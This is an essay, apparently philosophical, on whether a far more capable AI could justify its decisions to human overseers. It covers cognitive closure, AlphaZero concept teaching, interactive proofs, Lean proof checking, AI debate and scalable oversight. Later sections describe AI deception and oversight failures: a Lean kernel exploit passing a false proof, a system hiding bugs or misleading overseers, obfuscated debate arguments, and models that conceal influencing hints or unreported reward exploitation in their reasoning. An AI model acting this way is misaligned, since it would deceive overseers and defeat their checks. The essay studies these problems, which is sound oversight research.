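The first premise follows from the definition of justification. Most of the debate is about the second, but the third may be weaker. In 1854 the physician John Snow showed officials in a London parish that cholera deaths clustered around one water pump, and they disabled it. The officials had no concept of a cholera bacterium, but they could assess his evidence. Humans have general concepts, such as evidence, risk and harm, that they can apply to things they don't understand. Ants have nothing comparable, so nobody could make a case like Snow's to them.

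These general concepts would not always be enough. Snow's officials knew what it meant for fewer people to die. But if a system wanted to do something to humanity with a benefit beyond human concepts, as near-light-speed travel is beyond the ants' concepts, people could not assess that benefit even in outline. They could still assess the costs they understood.

Ants also lack language, writing and science. Their chemical signals can mark a trail or raise an alarm, but an ant can't use them to define a new signal. Humans define new words with old ones, ask questions when they don't understand, and write down what they work out so the next generation can build on it. Nobody in 1500 had the concept of an electron, but teenagers with the same kind of brain now learn it at school.

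Conitzer considers the possibility that language, culture and help from AI could extend human understanding indefinitely. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the maximum, which he doubts because humans appeared so recently. But humans could keep up only if they could eventually learn everything important, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He thinks there is some evidence against it, because physicists still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its discovery.

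A shared language doesn't guarantee shared concepts either. Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) compares humans facing a problem beyond their abilities to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. People who stayed five for their whole lives could chat with physicists and repeat that time slows down when you go very fast, but they could never learn the theory. So a gap of the same kind as the ants' seems possible between two language users.

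Even so, these people, unlike ants, could ask the physicists what they were doing, notice that the answer made no sense to them, and refuse to go along with it. Relatedly, McGinn says that a limited mind can recognise a problem without being able to form the solution. This matters if a powerful system has a duty either to justify its decisions or not to impose them, because humans who could not follow a justification could still notice that they had not received one.

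### Are humans universal explainers?

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, thinks that the comparison with lower animals is a mistake. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, considers the worry that humans might be like insects to an advanced AI, and replies roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. Any computer with a certain basic set of operations can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
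3. Human brains have that set of operations.
4. So humans can think anything that an AI can, unless they run out of time or memory.
5. Technology can give humans as much of both as the AI has.

The second step is standard computer science, but carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. In *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, one commenter uses himself in kindergarten as an example. He could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, and so could have performed any computational operation. But he would have had no idea why he was performing any of it, and if he forgot part of it he could not have worked it out again. Likewise, someone with endless time and paper could work through an AI's decision by hand, reach the same answer, and still not know why it was a good one.

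The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality could be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a separate argument, Deutsch replies that if the obstacle isn't speed or memory, Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable. Deutsch considers that equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

This doesn't follow, as McGinn's notion of cognitive closure shows. A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, but electrons aren't supernatural or inexplicable, because there is an explanation that monkeys can't understand. Deutsch would answer that humans made a jump to universality that monkeys never made. Perhaps they did, but that is the point in dispute. In the book he accepts that there could conceivably be several levels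 of universality, and only tentatively assumes that nobody can reach one without the others.

McGinn doesn't prove that humans are closed to anything. His main example is how brains produce consciousness, and he admits that the long history of failure to explain it is suggestive but hardly conclusive. He also notes that John Locke, in the seventeenth century, thought humans could never reach the true science of matter, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

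Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce the true theory of something, or they might have the true theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. In Conitzer's example of quantum physics, people have a successful theory that they don't grasp intuitively. Physicists may have no satisfying picture of what is going on, but they use the theory to design working devices and can tell a good argument about it from a bad one. Since people can assess reasons they don't grasp intuitively, quantum physics is weak evidence that a system's reasons would be out of reach. Overseers who understood a system only as well as physicists understand quantum theory could still catch it in a mistake.

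Deutsch and Conitzer also disagree less than they seem to. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch says that part of the supposed gap between ants and humans is only a difference in hardware, which adding more hardware would fix. If a concept required a special piece of brain, an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it. He guesses that rewiring an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, though he thinks doing so would be highly immoral.

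Conitzer sets all of this aside by assuming "no cyborgs and no biohacking", meaning that human brains stay roughly as they are and people use AI only by communicating with it. So both views could be right, since people might be unable to grasp some concepts now but able to learn them after an upgrade. Being able to understand a training change after an upgrade is little help to an overseer who has to approve it this week.

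More than a fifth of Americans in a national survey scored at the lowest level of literacy, and Patel asked Deutsch whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they learned the culture it depends on. He thinks most of them are held back by what they know and want, and that hardware is the obstacle only in cases such as brain damage. Patel thought differences in cognitive ability were a more likely explanation. If he is right, many of the people a decision affects may be unable to learn a concept that other humans can learn.

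In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Taner Edis point out that people also extend their minds with external tools, which they can combine in endless ways. They conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring humans closer to solving it. Nobody could show that, so the demand does little to settle whether closure exists. A similar demand is more reasonable when the claim comes from a system that has power over people and tells them they could not understand its reasons, because the system could at least try to teach them first.

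Humans may also have concepts that the system lacks. McGinn holds that nobody can form the concept of an experience they have never had, so someone born blind can't grasp what seeing red is like, and humans can't grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. Conitzer considers an AI that far surpasses humans intellectually but has no first-person experience. If someone told it that a treatment was agony, it might not fully understand the reason. But it could learn how people behave when they are in pain and how much they would give up to avoid it, and that might be enough to assess most reasons of this kind.

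### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to test whether a more capable system has ideas that humans can't learn, because programs have outplayed the best humans for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the program's internal representations nevertheless corresponded to many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that humans did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

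The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights on the activity inside AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible lines of play. They searched for a small set of weights that separated the line it preferred from several worse ones at every step. If the weights also separated good lines from bad ones in other positions, those positions could serve as examples of the concept.

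This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered twice. First, they kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know them. This student studied example positions, and the researchers checked whether it then chose better moves in new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could represent them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Many of the candidates were ideas that humans or the student already knew, or applied to only one position, so the 97.6% is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that nobody can teach.

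Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one gave them a name or a verbal description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
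| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen for two lesser pieces a few moves later, a kind of trade human players learn early to avoid. Each part of the plan was familiar, but the combination was new. The grandmaster called another of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept "not natural".

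The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The player who gained the most had solved none of the first 12 puzzles, and someone who scores that low will probably do better next time by luck alone. The grandmasters may also have learned a general habit of looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the gain, but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time.

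Still, it was the right kind of test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. An "ultra-strong" learning system has to communicate what it has learned in a form that humans can use, and it passes if they can then solve problems that they could not solve before. The grandmasters' results met this standard to a modest extent, in a game where machines have long been far ahead of humans. So even when a system is much better than people at something, they may be able to learn some of its new ideas.

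It remains unclear how many of the network's ideas the grandmasters could not learn, since the researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another AI. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to 50–65%, and they describe the representations there as "alien". But a low score only shows that those human concepts are hard to find. The network may be using other concepts that people could learn, as the grandmasters did.

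Schut's grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero any questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that would tutor players. It would find out what a player already understood, introduce a new concept under an invented name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. An invented name could help because, as Schut and colleagues note, describing a new concept in ordinary words will make it sound like an old one.

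Suppose the system in the opening case favours its training change because of a property that no human has a word for. It could show the overseers a hundred training changes, label the ones that had the property, and continue until they could spot it in new cases. They would then have the concept but not yet a justification. The grandmasters and AlphaZero already shared a standard for winning, but the overseers would still have to learn why the property matters for anything they care about.

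### Raising human ability at each step

Even if humans could learn every concept, they might not learn fast enough. A system that redesigned itself every month could build each generation's concepts on the previous generation's, and people who had missed a few generations would have a lot to catch up on.

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes that before each round of self-improvement, the system devise a test of whether humans are about as intelligent as its next version will be. It would then find a way to raise human intelligence to that level through changes to the brain, and only afterwards improve itself. If this worked, both sides would become far more intelligent than anyone is today, but the gap between them would never become radical.

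Cortese offers this as an alternative to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have an AI work out what humanity would want if it were smarter. Conitzer's council would have much the same job. Cortese would instead make humanity smarter and let people speak for themselves, which avoids guessing what someone would want if they had a different mind.

The plan depends on technology that doesn't exist. Cortese suggests neurotechnology, biotechnology or nanotechnology, or gradually replacing parts of the brain with computer simulations. He admits that humans would change more slowly than the AI. A program can change itself by rewriting a file, while a brain that changed too much at once might no longer belong to the same person.

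Cortese's plan also assumes that the system would treat raising human intelligence as a necessary step in improving itself. Cortese argues that the system might easily have had more problems to solve before each upgrade, so raising human intelligence could be one of them. But the system doesn't need smarter humans to write a better version of itself. It would keep that step only as long as it kept the goal behind that step, and it could drop the goal in any redesign. Cortese presents the plan as a way to avoid having to build goals that survive repeated redesign, but the plan depends on such a goal.

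Some people would refuse to have their brains altered. Cortese can't easily support forcing them, since he objects to his rivals' plans for violating human autonomy. A gap would then open between enhanced and unenhanced people, who would have to justify themselves to each other.

After many rounds, those who accept would be assessing the system's reasons with minds that the system had largely designed. They might find its reasons convincing because the reasons were good, or because the system had shaped what they found convincing. Their assessment would hardly be independent, and the gap could be radical after all.

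A slower plan, which would not alter anyone's brain, would make the system wait before each redesign until its overseers had learned the concepts behind the last one. The overseers would have to show this by Michie's standard, which is to solve problems they could not solve before. This would work only for concepts that unaltered humans can learn, and a company whose rivals did not wait would be under pressure to skip the lessons.

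## Checking a result without understanding it

Humans who could not learn a system's concepts in time might still be able to check its results. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 does. They don't need to know how someone found the numbers or whether that person is honest. If humans could check enough of a system's claims this way, the intelligence gap would stay bounded even though they could neither find the system's answers themselves nor follow its reasoning.

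Other claims are harder to check. Suppose a system claims that exactly three million settings of some control software are safe. It can provide a list of three million settings, but the list can't show that no other setting is safe. If the software has 100 on/off switches, there are about $10^{30}$ settings, too many to check one by one. In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out how to check claims like this by questioning whoever makes them.

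### The sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who can ask randomly chosen questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A few years later, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, which checks a claimed total.

For example, suppose the prover claims that the formula "x or y" has 3 satisfying assignments, meaning that three of the four ways to set x and y to 0 (false) or 1 (true) make it true. The expression $x + y - xy$ equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the prover is claiming that its four values add up to 3. The prover and verifier work modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. This lets the verifier give x and y any of 97 values, not just 0 and 1.

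1. The prover leaves x open, writes it as X, and adds the expression for y = 0, which is X, to the expression for y = 1, which is 1. It sends the total, $X + 1$.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 2, and checks that they add up to 3. The prover could have made up $X + 1$ to pass this check, so the verifier picks a random number, 5. Since $5 + 1 = 6$, the prover now has to defend the value 6.
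3. The prover puts x = 5 into the original expression, leaves y open, and sends $5 + Y - 5Y$, or $5 - 4Y$.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 1, and checks that they add up to 6. It picks another random number, 7, for which $5 - 4Y$ is −23.
5. The verifier works out the original expression for x = 5 and y = 7. It gets $5 + 7 - 35 = -23$, which matches, so it accepts the claim.

Suppose that the prover lies and claims 4. The line $X + 1$ would fail the check in step 2, so the prover has to send a different line, such as $2X + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. But two different lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend the value 11 when the true value is 6. It then needs a second false line, which again agrees with the true one at one point at most. Unless the verifier picks one of these points, the last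 calculation exposes the lie. The verifier picks such a point with probability at most 1/97 in each round, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. If the verifier runs the whole protocol three times, the probability falls below 1 in 100,000.

The verifier's choices have to be unpredictable. A prover who knew that the verifier would pick 5 could claim 4 and send $77 + 44X$. Modulo 97, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 5 is 6, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would accept the false claim.

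With two variables, the verifier could have counted the assignments faster by hand. But with 100 variables the protocol takes 100 rounds, while counting takes about $10^{30}$ steps. (Longer formulas produce curves instead of straight lines, so the verifier has to use a much larger number than 97.)

In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle by questioning a prover in a reasonable amount of time. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. ("Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Shamir's theorem means that the two classes contain the same questions. One of them is which player would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if both played perfectly. So a beginner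 could question a perfect player and become almost certain that White would win, without learning how White should play.

The theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing power. A real system might have the answer but be unable to do the calculations needed to prove it to the verifier. The protocol also starts from a formula that both sides accept, and few decisions have such a formula.

### Proofs that no human has read

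Mathematicians have the most experience of relying on results whose proofs they haven't followed. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so he looked for a way to check it by computer. Today most of this checking uses Lean, a programming language in which an author writes out every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel then confirms that each step follows from the axioms.

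In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles had proved it in a 129-page paper in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to close. The agents followed a simplified version of his argument, so they added certainty to a proof that specialists already understood.

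The company Axiom Math did something similar for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math reports that its agents needed 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from October, was new mathematics. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. OpenAI also released a Lean version. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. So at least one expert could follow the proof well enough to recognise a new idea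 in it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, is the most extreme case of a result that people haven't read in full. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it in November as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports his statement that the proof, if printed, would be far too long for any human to check. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

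Using Lean to check another program's work isn't circular, because Lean's kernel is a small piece of conventional software that works nothing like a language model. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel in several languages, and these are unlikely to share a bug. Mint reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

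These precautions address a real problem. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026), would have let a malicious program get any theorem past the kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that an attacker could exploit a different bug in nanoda at the same time. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the report, according to the passage skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

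Anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof could find the trick. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online post, offers a bet that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny. A far more capable system would presumably be better than Kumar at finding such bugs, and it might want to hide them. The best defence so far is to use checkers that have themselves been proved correct, although someone also has to check that those proofs cover the right property.

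### The dispute over understanding

OpenAI announced in September that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The answer is yes. The run took 88 hours and used thousands of agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long but contains little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide, as Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* notes.

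Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a declaration that Terence Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, says that airdropping someone on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. In the past, solving a famous problem required new insights, so a solution was a reliable sign that someone had them. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them. AI companies now pursue solutions as a benchmark, and the medallists fear that results will arrive faster than anyone can absorb them.

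De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because no human could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. With AI, a proof can now be logical without being intelligible. They add that an intelligible argument can also fail to be a proof, when it conveys a grand idea but has gaps. They conclude that OpenAI has provided an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but perhaps not a solution.

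Not everyone agrees that understanding is the goal. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), points out that the classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one person could fully absorb. He expects that interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians working together, and he doesn't regard that as a defect.

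Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding matters for more than mathematicians' enjoyment, because without it people don't know what to ask. An engineer can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, but Cohn writes that when non-mathematicians formulate a mathematical question, it usually isn't the one that would help them most. Overseers who could use an AI's certificates to verify any claim about a training change, but understood nothing about the change, would have the same trouble. They might check many claims without asking about the one that mattered.

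Cohn's complaint about current AI proofs is more hopeful. He finds them cryptic, messy and full of needless complications, because the models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. People can sometimes fix these faults afterwards. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it in human terms. The paper provided both verification and understanding, but it dealt with a single proof of manageable length rather than 17 million lines.

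Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, uses this case to argue that a society has to maintain its capacity for understanding. The nine mathematicians could translate the proof only because they had trained for years, and he thinks the United States is weakening that training. George Washington University, for example, admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. He also describes researchers who worked out how a small neural network did modular arithmetic. They could do this because they recognised the Fourier transforms it was using, whereas someone who had never studied them would have seen only numbers. If people stopped learning mathematics because machines could certify it, they would gradually get worse at interpreting both the results and the machines.

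### Where certificates stop

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Rute (2025) gives a two-line example in *A better Lean checker*. The first line makes the plus sign between whole numbers stand for multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which Lean accepts because 1 × 0 is 0. The kernel has made no mistake, and the standard tools report no problem.

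Park describes subtler failures in attempts to formalise the Erdős disproof. One automated system lacked the background theory it needed, so it filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed Lean's checks while proving nothing. Another team completed a formalisation, but only by assuming the two deepest results the argument relies on. The resulting theorem was true as stated, but a reader who skipped its list of assumptions would have thought it proved more than it did.

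The Fermat team guarded against this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the statement already in Mathlib. The agents also checked one another's intermediate statements and caught several false ones early. Missing one could only have wasted time, because the kernel would have rejected any proof that relied on it. Readers who trust the kernel therefore need to understand only one of the 13 million lines, along with the definitions it uses.

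This ratio is the best thing about formal proof, but it depends on a short goal. Axiom Math has also formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, turning about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Other mathematicians will build on the formalised definitions as well as the theorems, so people who know the subject have to check that far more than one line has the intended meaning.

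Park wants AI systems that make consequential decisions to put the claims those decisions depend on into a form that machines can check. He accepts that a valid proof could still rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective, or answer a badly specified question. The requirement would still help the overseers in the opening case a little, because the system could certify that it had compared four thousand changes and that this one ranked first for speed.

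The overseers mostly want to know whether the successor would still ask before doing anything irreversible, and nobody has a formal definition of "irreversible". Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, while sending an email is irreversible but usually doesn't matter. Someone could write a definition, and the system might then prove that its successor would ask before any action that met it, although proofs about one's own successor face a separate difficulty in logic. The overseers would still have to judge whether the definition captured what they cared about, because the proof couldn't establish that.

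### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to check answers that have no formal statement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. For example, one system might argue that the successor would always ask before doing anything irreversible. Its opponent could reply that the successor wiped a disk without asking in trial 4,113, and the judge would only have to look at that trial.

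Debate resembles the sum-check protocol, in which the verifier tests a huge sum by following one path through it. In a debate, the opponent chooses the path by attacking the weakest step. Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who hears only one side can settle only questions whose answer has a short proof, such as whether 8,051 has a divisor other than 1 and itself.

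They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

All of this assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this assumption fails, and calls the failure the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible divisors into a thousand blocks and makes a separate claim for each block that it contains no divisor. Its opponent knows that the number isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without revealing any divisors. But to identify a false step, the opponent would have to find a divisor, and no practical method is known for numbers of that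 size.

In this case the opponent could explain the quick test to the judge. In other subjects the opponent might have only a well-founded suspicion that a long argument contains a flaw. The judge can't just reject every long argument, because some are sound, and can't just accept every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, because one may still be there.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each step is true. The prover then picks a step and says whether that estimate is too high or too low, and they argue about the step in the same way.

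In the example, the estimator could give each block a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. The prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. If the blocks are independent, the chance that none of the thousand contains a divisor is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the judge has no good reason to accept the claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under this protocol an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions hold when the estimates change slightly. The argument about blocks is unstable, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the total from 37% to 90%. So if the only argument for a true claim is long and unstable, an honest prover may be unable to establish it.

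Experiments with real judges have had encouraging results, mostly on one kind of task. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people questions about a story that they could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had the story, and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser who might be lying. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

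In both experiments the debaters had an advantage over the judge in access to the text, not in reasoning ability, and they could settle many disputes by quoting it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried tasks, such as mathematics and logic, in which the judge could see everything but was a weaker reasoner. Debate still worked better than a single adviser who might be wrong, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the weak judge answer alone.

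Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often weaker systems could successfully oversee stronger ones. They measured ability in Elo points, the scale for ranking chess players, on which a player 400 points stronger than an opponent would be expected to score about 91%. They estimated that oversight of a system 400 points stronger would succeed 51.7% of the time in their debate game and 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code, with lower rates at wider gaps. All these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures may have changed, but a self-designing AI could end up far more than 400 points ahead. A judge may also side with the more persuasive debater when it is wrong, which is a problem for explanations in general.

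### Letting models judge research proposals

If human judges can't keep up, a company might use AI judges instead. The overseers' training change is a research proposal, and models have been tested directly on judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that a human would agree 77% of the time.

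With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the best model may have been little better than chance. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree about which proposal is better, so a model that disagrees with the labels is not always wrong. But newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

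Models from the same year proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, but Lean could reject every failed proof during those runs. A bad research proposal can look fine until someone has carried it out. The overseers could probably check a plan better by training a small successor and counting how often it asks for approval than by asking another model to review it.

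## Whether an explanation from a more capable system can be believed

Overseers can't always try out a plan on a small successor first. When they can't, they have to rely largely on what the system tells them, and its explanation may well convince them. But a system much more capable than they are might explain a bad plan just as convincingly. This suggests an argument that it could never justify anything to them:

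1. A far more capable system could give humans a convincing explanation of almost any decision, good or bad.
2. If humans would accept an explanation whether it was true or false, their acceptance is no evidence that it is true.
3. People whose acceptance doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true can't assess those reasons.
4. A justification has to address someone who can assess it.
5. So the system could persuade humans, but it could not justify its decisions to them.

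This argument also applies to short explanations that use only familiar words. The problem would remain even if every decision were simple enough for humans to understand.

### How much acceptance proves

The second premise follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Here the evidence is that the overseers find the explanation convincing:

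$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{convinced})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{convinced})}=\frac{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the system is to convince them if the plan is good than if it is bad.

Suppose the overseers start out 60% confident that a training change is good, which is odds of 3 to 2. A system of modest ability convinces them of 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so being convinced should raise their odds to 9 to 2, or 82% confidence. A later version argues much better and convinces them of 99% of good changes and 90% of bad ones. The ratio is now only 1.1, so although they are convinced more often, being convinced should raise their confidence only from 60% to 62%.

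However, a system that could defend a bad change might not do so. If the later version admitted to nine in ten bad changes instead of defending them, it would convince the overseers of only 9% of the bad ones. The ratio would be 11, and their confidence should rise to 94%. So the argument holds only if the system, besides arguing well, is willing to mislead people or is often mistaken itself. The overseers can't settle this by asking the system whether it is honest, because a dishonest system would also say yes.

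The first premise also fails for reasons that people can check for themselves. No amount of eloquence makes 83 × 96 come to 8,051.

When people can't check an explanation, it may convince them even though it is unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what drove the decision. A faithful explanation may also convince them because the system argues well, in which case they would have accepted bad reasons just as readily. Researchers have tested current models for both problems.

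### Whether models mention what influenced them

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, their working in ordinary language, before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether this working mentions what changes a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

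Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose developers have published the weights. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One kind, for example, claimed that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and another model, acting as judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Young also searched for keywords, a cruder method, to compare the chain of thought with the final answer that a user would read. Six of the models show the range:

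| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (judge) | Reasoning mentioned it (keywords) | Final answer mentioned it (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
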